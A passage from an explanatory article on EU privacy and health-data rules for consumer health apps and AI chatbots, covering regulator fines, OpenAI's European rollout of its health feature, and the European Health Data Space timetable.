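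Regulators have fined two services similar to consumer health apps. In 2023 the French authority fined the health website Doctissimo €380,000 for several breaches, including collecting health data through online quizzes without valid consent. A diet app's intake questionnaire is much like such a quiz. In 2025 the Italian authority imposed a €5 million fine on the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot which the company had marketed as good for users' mood. The authority found that the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data, an inadequate privacy notice and no effective age check. Both cases concern how a service collects data, and neither settles how much of a profile an operator may send to a model provider.

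OpenAI avoided some of these questions by keeping the first version of its health feature out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. The feature was available in the other countries that ChatGPT supports. OpenAI gave no reason on its help page. Hospital connections worked only in the US, but that doesn't explain why Europeans couldn't connect Apple Health. The GDPR's consent rules are a plausible reason, since Switzerland and the UK have similar laws. Medical device rules are another, because European regulators can treat software that interprets a patient's results as a device that needs approval.

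Europeans can still type their blood-sugar readings into ordinary ChatGPT. When they do, OpenAI is the controller and needs an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data, even though they aren't using a health feature.

### The European Health Data Space

European patients will soon be able to get more records in a form that apps can use. The European Health Data Space, Regulation 2025/327, has been in force since March 2025, but most of its provisions apply later.

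| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | General application of the regulation |
| 26 March 2029 | Patients' electronic access to summaries and prescriptions |
| 26 March 2031 | The same access to laboratory results, medical images and discharge reports |

Patients will be able to view these records free of charge, download them in a common European format, restrict who may see them and find out who has seen them. Under this timetable, Anna could download her metformin and sertraline prescriptions in 2029 and her blood-sugar results in 2031, although some countries already offer more. Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR still protects the data after she gives it to an app.

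The regulation also covers wellness apps whose makers claim they work with health record systems. The makers will have to meet technical requirements, add a label valid for at most three years and register the app in an EU database. Anna will be able to choose which kinds of app data go into her medical record, and none may go there without her consent. These rules deal with data moving from the app to the record. They don't entitle a nutrition app to fetch the record by itself, and the label won't show which parts of her profile the app sends to a model provider.

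Another part of the regulation will give approved researchers access to health data, including data from wellness apps, from 2029 at the earliest. Companies with ten or more employees may have to supply this data. Researchers will normally receive it in anonymised form, or as coded data in a secure environment if their work requires it, and people can opt out. Anna's food diary could therefore reach researchers she doesn't know, under stricter controls than most model providers apply to her prompts.
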